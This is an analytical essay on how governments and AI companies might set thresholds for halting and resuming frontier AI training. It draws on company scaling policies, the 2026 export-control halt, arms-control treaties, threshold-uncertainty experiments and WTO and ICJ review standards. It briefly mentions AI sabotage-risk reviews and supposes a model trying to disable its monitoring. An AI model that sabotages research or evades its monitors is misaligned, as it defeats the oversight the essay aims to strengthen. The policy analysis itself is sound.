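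A procedure like IDEA would have avoided most of these faults, since its experts give ranges and all of them reconsider, not only the outliers. The survey is therefore weak evidence against expert judgment in general. It also picked up things the tasks had missed, such as the model's difficulty revising a plan in response to new information. But the staff disagreed widely even about their own work, with estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranging from 30% to 700%.

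METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. A panel deciding whether to allow a new training run could not wait for evidence from public use. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it did not remove anything.

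Anthropic called its own position a "gray zone". When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so it did not have to make a close call. States could do something similar by keeping training halted whenever a test was inconclusive. This would be a far greater burden on them than writing a report is on a company, and the halt would never end if the tests stayed inconclusive. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers about the next one.

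During this period, Anthropic also changed the warning threshold for a trial in which biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help. It had set an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model had to be much more helpful to trigger the warning. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose group averaged 6.6 failures, but the group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, which was approaching the old limit. Anthropic may well have been right that the new figure represents the danger better, but outsiders had no evidence of this beyond its own statement.

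### A promise to wait, rewritten

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was close to a self-imposed resumption test. The third version of the policy replaced that commitment with narrower promises.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The other two reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at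 the highest levels. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if a trust that oversees the company asks for a review.

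Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors can all make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Under the first promise, a delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if nobody has found the risk acceptable. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

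In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI thought it better on balance for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Competition should matter less under a binding international halt, because rivals would have to stop too, but the thresholds would still be ambiguous.

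Anthropic has also had to reword its threshold for automated research repeatedly. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. This is much closer to the old upper level than to the lower one, which had become hard to rule out, though sabotage by AI systems now has its own threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubled" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year, which would normally take two. In July Anthropic added that it would not count as doubling if AI sped up research a great deal but other sources of progress shrank so much that the overall pace stayed the same. The company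 admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement by being a superhuman research scientist or by helping OpenAI produce each new generation of models five times as fast for several months. OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for assessing the first criterion. The second includes a number, but the framework doesn't define how much improvement makes a generation or how many months are "several". A critic complained in June 2026 that the threshold was hardly falsifiable as written.

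It would also be slow. If "several" months means six, OpenAI would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years before anyone could confirm that its models had crossed the threshold. Even then the evidence might be poor. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range). If one of the better-measured trends is uncertain by a factor of three, even Anthropic's doubling could be hard to detect.

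The critic would instead halt development once an independent body found that AI succeeded half the time at tasks that take people two months. That threshold would be much clearer, but someone would have to build enough two-month tasks and measure how long people take to do them.

Measurement has worked better for hacking. Under the same framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than High, but in August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for its forthcoming model, Astra. In September the security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target.

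On Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra averaged 100%, compared with 85% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated network attacks it also averaged 100%, compared with 94%, and on evasion tasks the two models averaged 52% and 51%. These scores helped in judging whether Astra belonged in a category defined in words, but they could not settle the question, because the definition depends on hardened targets. The tasks on which Astra averaged 100% also cannot measure the next model's improvement.

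Astra's failures against fully hardened targets are weaker evidence than its successes, because it might have succeeded with a better setup. When Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code, the model's best result with the standard setup was 190-fold, less than half of what it achieved with an experimental one.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government halted the use of two AI models and then allowed it again. The order covered access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

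On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). DW reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

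The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. There was no public threshold for how easy getting around the safeguards had to be before the government would step in. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

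Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. But according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

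Officials could act quickly on a new concern because they didn't first have to agree on an evaluation, and they ended the halt in under three weeks, compared with 20 months for the 737 MAX grounding. However, the FAA listed the aircraft's seven safety issues and described how it had tested the changes, whereas nobody outside the talks with Anthropic could check whether the two models had become safer or the government had changed its mind.

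Moving quickly was also less dangerous here than it would be at the end of a pause, because the government could have ordered the models offline again if the new safeguards had failed. The dispute was also between one government and a company subject to its laws. China could hardly accept a test of whether a model served American interests, or a test whose text it was not allowed to read.

Some researchers have tried to define thresholds across borders. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, describe a two-day workshop where 20 participants from several jurisdictions generally agreed on two thresholds for automated AI research. A laboratory crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers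 would. AI agents cross the second when they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people. Both definitions are far more specific than "significant", but both are hard to measure without running the dangerous experiment. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so the participants did not have to settle who would decide that a laboratory had crossed one.

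## Why do states find numbers easier to agree on?

Rival governments have to agree on a test before either can apply it, and some terms are much easier to agree on than others. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In one of his informal experiments, 40 people each wrote down a claim to part of $100, without communicating with a partner who was doing the same. Neither partner would get anything if their claims added up to more than $100, and 36 of the 40 people claimed exactly $50. In another experiment, people played the commanders of opposing armies, who could avoid a battle only by drawing the same boundary on a map, and 28 of the 45 drew it along the river.

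Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out enough that each side expects the other to settle on it. It does not have to be fair or even sensible. Bargainers who can talk also need focal points, because each would usually accept a little less than they are asking for, and the other side knows it. Someone who has retreated from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. The best defence of a conspicuous line is Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", since no other stopping point is as obvious.

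States often find a round number easier to agree on. Governments that had to fund UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, considered many complicated formulas and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. A number can end the bargaining more easily than a standard such as "acceptable risk". It may also make a breach more visible, and it gives leaders something more definite to defend at home.

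But Schelling thought that agreements reached without full communication needed terms that differed from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree, so he did not favour numbers as such. In the Second World War both sides kept to "no gas", largely without negotiating. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. By this reasoning, a ban on all AI training would be easier to maintain than a compute cap, since a state that breaks a cap can say it has gone only slightly over.

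Powers of ten stand out among possible caps. The MIRI draft uses 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives 10²⁵ as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals. A careful calculation of risk would be unlikely to produce either number exactly. Powers of ten also make small increases awkward, because the next conspicuous limit after 10²⁴ is ten times higher, and a government that proposed doubling the cap would have to explain why it should not be tripled.

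### 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how quickly a number can end bargaining. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the US chose the treaty's limit on underground nuclear tests. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow in 1974. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had failed to finish a larger agreement on strategic weapons and wanted a success to show for their summit.

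The figure was easy to accept partly because it hardly affected the American weapons programme and the treaty would not take effect until 1976. Until then, both countries could test their next generation of warheads. The American ones had yields of roughly two to seven times the limit.

Seeing a breach was much harder than agreeing on the number. Analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the seismic waves it sent through the earth, using a formula of this form:

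magnitude = *A* + *B* log(yield) + correction for the test site.

They had derived *A* and *B* mainly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. An explosion in Kazakhstan produces stronger waves than one of the same size in Nevada, so without a correction the formula overestimates its size. The problem was already apparent in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

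In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed to a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Legal tests near the limit could therefore look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that even the 1977 correction was a way to avoid confronting Moscow. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the accusations came from a failure to allow properly for geology.

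Random error added to the confusion. The official uncertainty was a factor of two, which means 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with a perfect correction, if a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about ten would appear to break the treaty. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet results were within the scatter expected from legal tests. They also report that in 1988 the American government's preferred technique measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140.

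The treaty was also hard to defend in Washington, despite its clear limit. Some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, and van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a full test ban exaggerated this uncertainty to delay further limits. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the two governments signed new verification procedures in June 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the treaty's ratification to that December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on the limit.

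Still, the dispute remained limited. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two because they expected to detect sustained cheating and thought an occasional undetected test would bring little military advantage. Inspectors inside a data centre could probably count operations more accurately than seismologists could measure a distant explosion. But governments would need to agree on how to count before the first suspicious result, while neither yet knows whom the method will favour.

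### Ships built to fit a treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited objects that were much easier to see. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets long-term ceilings on each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each have 175,000. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

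The negotiators still had to bargain over individual ships, and they were flexible about these so that they could keep the simple ratio. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes the compromise, in which Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two similar ones, and Britain gained the right to build two. Britain could also temporarily keep 558,950 tons, about 34,000 more than its eventual ceiling.

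Navies then built around the limits. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit a country's total cruiser tonnage, and the powers were soon competing to build cruisers of about that size. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the carrier limits, and that Japan designed a small carrier, *Ryūjō*, to take advantage of this. Each country could also convert two capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap into large carriers, as the United States did with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty also limited carriers, but its most prominent numbers applied to battleships, which mattered less than carriers in the next war.

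The numbers helped some leaders at home more than others. Another encyclopedia entry, *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, lists domestic demand for lower spending among the pressures that led to the conference, and American politicians could also point to equality with Britain. In Japan, naval officers who had wanted at least 70% of the American total resented getting 60%. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A vaguer promise of "adequate" fleets might have offended them less, but it would not have limited any country's fleet.

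### Iran's enrichment limits

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers shows that a limit can work without being a round number. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It was also to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Zero enrichment would have been a more obvious focal point, but Iran refused to stop enriching despite years of Western demands.

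These limits made a breach easy to see. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran exceeded both within about a week of each other in July 2019, and international inspectors confirmed each breach without anyone having to argue about what "peaceful quantities" meant. But blame was still disputed, since Iran said it was responding to the American withdrawal. The limits also did not protect the deal from criticism in Washington. The Obama administration could say that Iran would now need a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb, but critics replied that the limits would expire and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles.

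### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In each of these treaties, the negotiators knew they were choosing a limit. A 151-kiloton test would not automatically cause a catastrophe. A compute cap, however, is supposed to keep states away from a real danger, and nobody knows where that danger starts. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tests how much this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

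They divided 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group and a separate €20 that they could not spend. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from their total. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

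In half the groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. The other 20 groups knew only that the computer would later pick a threshold between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and all 20 suffered the loss. In groups that were uncertain only about the threshold, students on average proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged a total of 158, but bought 77.

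The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves €0.95 (the price of the chip minus its €0.05 return) and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group needs 200 chips to be safe. If everyone else buys 20, a student who buys 19 saves €0.95 but raises the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, an expected cost of €0.15. Every student has the same reason to hold back. If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, one missing chip has an expected cost of €15/*R*, which exceeds €0.95 only if *R* is less than about 15.8.

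Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each:

| Possible thresholds | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
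| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups. The other three rows still support the theory, since cooperation broke down between a range of 10 and a range of 20.

States in an AI pause would face a similar temptation. A government that trained a system slightly above the cap would get all of the advantage, while the whole world would share the added risk, which might be small. Agreeing on a cap wouldn't remove this temptation, just as proposing targets didn't remove it for the students. Climate negotiators named 2°C as their limit in 2009, and Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges countries then made virtually guaranteed they would miss it. They recommend changing the incentives directly, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. For AI, the equivalent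 might be cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips.

The comparison is limited because the students played once, for small sums, and the outcome depended on their total contribution, whereas one reckless training run might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. More encouragingly, when students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. Governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be if they agree that it would be bad enough and know where the danger starts.

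Research during a pause could narrow the uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a ten-round version of the game in groups of six. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and received a more precise range halfway through. Cooperation improved, though not reliably, when the new range was within 10% of the expected value of $120, but not when it was within 30%. AI evaluators are far from either level of precision. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and therefore recommends acting conservatively.

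### Agreeing on words first

Vague wording can make an agreement possible by postponing the argument. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and they took 17 years to attach a temperature, 2°C, to the word. If they had insisted on a figure at the start, they might have had no convention under which to keep negotiating. The argument continued even after they chose a number, with negotiators discussing 1.5°C within a year, and the Paris Agreement mentions both figures.

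A pause that lasts until AI is "safe" could similarly attract governments that accept different levels of risk. They would get the halt sooner, and might learn enough during it to settle their differences. But although climate negotiators could go on disagreeing while emissions continued, governments that disagree about when a pause should end may see one of their number restart training and claim that the condition has been met.

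The test ban also shows why a number that is easy to agree on may not be a good one. Military planners could accept 150 kilotons because it barely constrained them, and it mattered even less as missiles became more accurate and needed smaller warheads. A compute cap well above what any company planned to use would probably be easy to negotiate for the same reason. Better algorithms would also make the cap less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite improvement by a factor of 3 a year, but Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60, so the cap could weaken much faster. A cap set at a tenth of the danger level would lose that margin in about 25 months at a factor of 3 a year, and in less than seven months at a factor of 60.

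### From a number for stopping to a number for resuming

Some recent proposals for the United States and China concentrate on when to stop. In September, Wagman (2026) suggested in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments agree on warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. They would slow or pause specified development work if the signs showed that dangerous capabilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. The signs include "rapid growth" in how much AI research AI does by itself, and "unusual increases" in computing power. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that neither side has to trust the other. That would be difficult until negotiators replaced "rapid" and "unusual" with figures.

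If states agreed on a numerical threshold for halting training, such as a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, they would then have inspectors, records and an accepted way of counting. Schelling observed that precedents influence negotiations far more than their logic justifies, so the next proposal would very likely be another figure in the same unit, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Agreeing on a number for stopping therefore makes states more likely to also use a number to limit training once it resumes.

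Focal points help much less in choosing a number for when training may resume. Compute is easy to count, but there is no similar unit of safety. Even for the compute cap, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the figure, partly by checking whether new models reach the same capabilities with less compute. The halt would also have become the status quo, which is itself a strong focal point. A government that preferred to wait could reject every proposed safety score, and its rival would struggle to explain why 95% was a more obvious place to settle than 97%.

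In the earlier treaties, the number that decided when restrictions would ease was usually a date. The naval powers agreed to a ten-year break in building battleships, with some exceptions, and Iran's limits on enrichment were to last 15 years. A date makes a good focal point, but Finke rates time limits low on accuracy. The Iran deal also gave expert judgment a role in one step. Some sanctions were to end after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. If the agency never reached that conclusion, those sanctions were still to end after eight years.

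## Can a court or tribunal check an expert determination?

Suppose an expert panel finds that AI training may resume. China accepts the finding, but the United States thinks the panel ignored important evidence. If nobody can check the panel's work, the US government must either accept the decision or leave the agreement. A treaty could let it appeal to a tribunal instead. But the judges would know much less about AI than the panel, so the treaty would have to settle how far they may question the panel's judgment.

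The standard of review is how closely a court checks a decision. At one extreme, judges decide the question afresh (*de novo* review). If the panel had estimated a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the judges would hear their own experts and produce their own estimate. At the other extreme (total deference), they would check only that the panel had followed the procedure, for example that every member had voted. Most courts work somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008) draws on US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter's view that a court reviewing a government agency should respect a "mood" rather than a body of rigid rules.

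International judges have often had to decide how closely to review expert judgments in disputes about food. The SPS Agreement, one of the 1994 accords that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. As Victor explains in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, the agreement promotes international standards but lets countries adopt stricter measures based on a scientific risk assessment. Each country chooses how much risk to accept. If another country objects to an import ban, it can complain to a first-instance tribunal, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body on points of law.

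In these cases a government has to justify a restriction, but a resumption panel would have to justify lifting one. When judges defer to a food regulator, they usually leave some protection in place. If they deferred to a resumption panel, they might let dangerous training go ahead.

### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), now the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. One scientist, Dr Lucier, told the tribunal that first heard the case that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from eating hormone-treated meat. The tribunal replied that a risk between zero and one in a million was not "scientifically identified".

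In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body rejected any such minimum. A government does not have to show that a risk exceeds a certain size, or express it as a number. It also does not have to follow the majority of scientists, and may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". The Appellate Body was especially willing to accept this where lives were at stake. A government may also consider what happens outside the laboratory, such as farmers misusing the hormones, because the agreement covers harm "in the real world where people live and work and die".

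The EC still lost, because the Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between the risk assessment and the ban and found none. The EC's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not cover the residues in meat from treated cattle. Lucier had not studied those residues either. The EC had also pointed to the danger of misuse without assessing it. For one hormone, MGA, there was almost no evidence, partly because the United States and Canada withheld assessments that they called proprietary and confidential.

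A resumption panel under the same standard could call a risk "low" without giving a figure, but it would have to assess that specific risk. General evidence that alignment methods are improving would not support a finding about training runs ten times larger than any before the halt. Copying the standard's tolerance for minority views unchanged would be dangerous, because a panel could then end a halt on the word of a few respected researchers who thought training was safe. Drafters could let a minority view justify continuing the halt but not ending it.

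### The second hormones case

The EC began new studies and in 2003 adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat treated with one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally banned meat treated with five others. The EC argued that the United States and Canada should lift the trade sanctions they had imposed over the old ban. The first-instance tribunal questioned six scientists. When they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported.

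In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body found that the tribunal had gone about this the wrong way. Judges should not try to determine whether a risk assessment is correct. They should start from the government's own assessment and take four steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and is legitimate science by the standards of the field, even if most scientists disagree.
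3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether those conclusions sufficiently justify the measure.

Judges may ask scientists for help with these steps, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the government.

One disagreement was over whether any dose of oestradiol was safe. The EC thought nobody could identify a safe threshold. The United States and Canada thought there was one and that the residues in meat were below it. Another scientist, Dr Cogliano, said the evidence had demonstrated neither position and the two sides were interpreting it with different assumptions. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence about much more capable ones. If the evidence could not settle that question, judges using the 2008 standard would probably have to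 accept a panel's finding whichever assumption the panel made.

The first-instance tribunal had reasoned that only a "critical mass" of new evidence could make the existing evidence insufficient and justify a provisional ban, because international experts had already assessed the hormones. The Appellate Body thought this too demanding and said that new evidence from a qualified and respected source could be enough if it called the old conclusions into question, even if it did not overturn the whole field. Under a similar rule for AI, one good study showing that a safety method fails could justify halting training again while researchers investigated.

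The Appellate Body also found that two of the tribunal's six scientific advisers had a conflict of interest, because they had taken part in an international committee that had discussed the same hormones. The United States and Canada protested that this finding would seriously limit the number of recognised scientists whom tribunals could consult (WTO, 2008). The shortage would probably be worse in AI, where many experts have ties to developers.

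The Appellate Body reversed the main findings against the new bans but could not decide whether the bans were legal. A decade after the first ruling, the parties still had no answer. The EC and the United States settled the following year with a deal on beef imports.

### How small is "negligible"?

Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for nearly a century, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia apples dispute*. In 2006 a six-member Australian team published an assessment of the risks of importing them. One risk was fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. The team estimated the chance of contamination at each of eight steps from the orchard to the border, and then how likely the disease was to reach a plant and spread. Where the science was uncertain, the members used their own judgment.

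The team used a probability range from zero to one in a million for events with a "negligible" likelihood. It used the same range for the chance that an infested apple would pass the bacteria to a plant, and treated every value as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two million. It expected about 150 million apples a year and estimated that 3.9%, or about 5.9 million, would carry the bacteria. At one in two million, these would cause about three transfers a year, before allowing for whether a suitable plant was nearby. At one in a billion, which most people would also call negligible, they would cause one transfer about every 170 years.

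Third World Network reports that New Zealand objected to the range, arguing that the maximum was inflated, that the team should not have treated all values as equally likely, and that the team had overestimated the volume of trade. The first-instance tribunal agreed that the choice of range was not "coherent and objective". It also complained that the team had given little information about how it had turned long discussions of the evidence into numbers.

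Australia argued on appeal that a government need only identify where it used expert judgment, not explain how the experts reached it, and that each judgment need only fall within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. In *Australia – Apples* (2010), the Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It held that expert judgment is part of an assessor's reasoning, so judges may examine it like any other reasoning, including at the intermediate steps. Judges may also find that several flaws together invalidate an assessment, even if no single flaw would. New Zealand said the ruling confirmed that none of the 16 measures in dispute had enough scientific support (University of Reading, 2010).

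An AI panel could make the same mistake with "negligible". Suppose it applied Australia's range for that word to the chance that a model tries to disable its monitoring during any one task. If the model handles a million tasks a day, the range's average of one in two million means about one attempt every two days.

New Zealand's victory did not prove that its apples were safe. The first-instance tribunal had also found that milder measures would protect Australia well enough, but the Appellate Body reversed this finding because flaws in Australia's assessment were not evidence that the alternatives would work. Similarly, if judges struck down a badly reasoned finding that training was too dangerous, that would not show that training was safe, so the treaty would need to keep the halt in place while the panel reconsidered.

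### One number out of three conditions

After the Fukushima disaster, South Korea banned some Japanese fish and required extra tests on other Japanese food. It wanted protection in three parts: radioactivity in food should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, it should be as low as reasonably achievable, and consumers' yearly dose should stay below 1 millisievert. Japan proposed the simpler measure of testing food for radioactive caesium and rejecting anything above a limit. The first-instance tribunal found that this would keep the dose below 1 millisievert, and concluded that Korea's measures restricted trade more than necessary.

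In *Korea – Radionuclides* (2019), the Appellate Body reversed that conclusion, and Korea kept its restrictions. The tribunal had acknowledged all three parts but had in effect tested Japan's proposal only against the number.

Judges under pressure will prefer the part of a test that is easiest to check. Suppose a treaty allowed training to resume if the risk was below 1% and as low as reasonably achievable. A panel's estimate of 0.9% would meet the first condition, but the risk would probably fail the second if six more months of safety work could cut it to 0.2%. The drafters of a hybrid test would therefore need to state that each condition must be met separately.

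### Whales killed for science

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took up a similar problem in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The international whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan used this exception to keep hunting in the Antarctic after the moratorium on commercial whaling. Its second programme there, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010.

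The judges ruled that a government cannot make a hunt scientific just by calling it so. They divided the treaty's phrase into two questions, whether the activity involved scientific research and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. They declined to define scientific research and accepted that JARPA II broadly qualified. For the second question, they asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, so they did not have to guess at officials' motives or decide whether the objectives were worthwhile. Japan first argued for much more deference but later in the case accepted a test of objective reasonableness, which it described in words taken from the 2008 hormones ruling.

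The sample sizes counted heavily against Japan. It had calculated in its research plan that scientists would need at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect one of the changes they wanted to study, yet it set the target at 50 of each. For minke whales, the calculations gave different sample sizes depending on what the scientists wanted to measure and how precisely, and Japan did not adequately explain the choices that led to about 850. Japan's own expert witness conceded that the scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly.

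The judges also compared the plan with what happened. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme, but only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. In one recent season it took just 103 minkes, partly because protesters' ships had disrupted the hunt. Yet Japan did not revise its objectives or targets, and it said the smaller catches could still produce useful results, which made the judges doubt that it had needed 850 minkes. They also found little sign that Japan had seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the hunt, and the programme had produced few scientific papers.

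The court found by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not fall within the exception and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada of Japan dissented, arguing that judges should ask only whether the government had acted reasonably and in good faith, and should not assess a programme's scientific merits. Judge Abraham of France thought the majority had given too little weight to the presumption that states act in good faith. Judges Bennouna and Yusuf also voted against.

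Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill them, but Japan began the hunt anyway in December 2015. In 2019 Japan left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

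### What a resumption panel would have to write down

To survive this kind of review, a panel that allowed training to resume would need to keep a fairly detailed record:

- the exact question it answered, including the size of training run and the period covered;
- the evidence it used, and its reasons for setting aside any important study;
- each member's estimates and reasons, before and after discussion;
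- the meaning of words such as "negligible", and the source of every numerical range;
- the rule for combining the estimates, and when the panel chose it;
- the safer options it considered, such as a smaller increase in the compute cap;
- the members' financial and professional interests.

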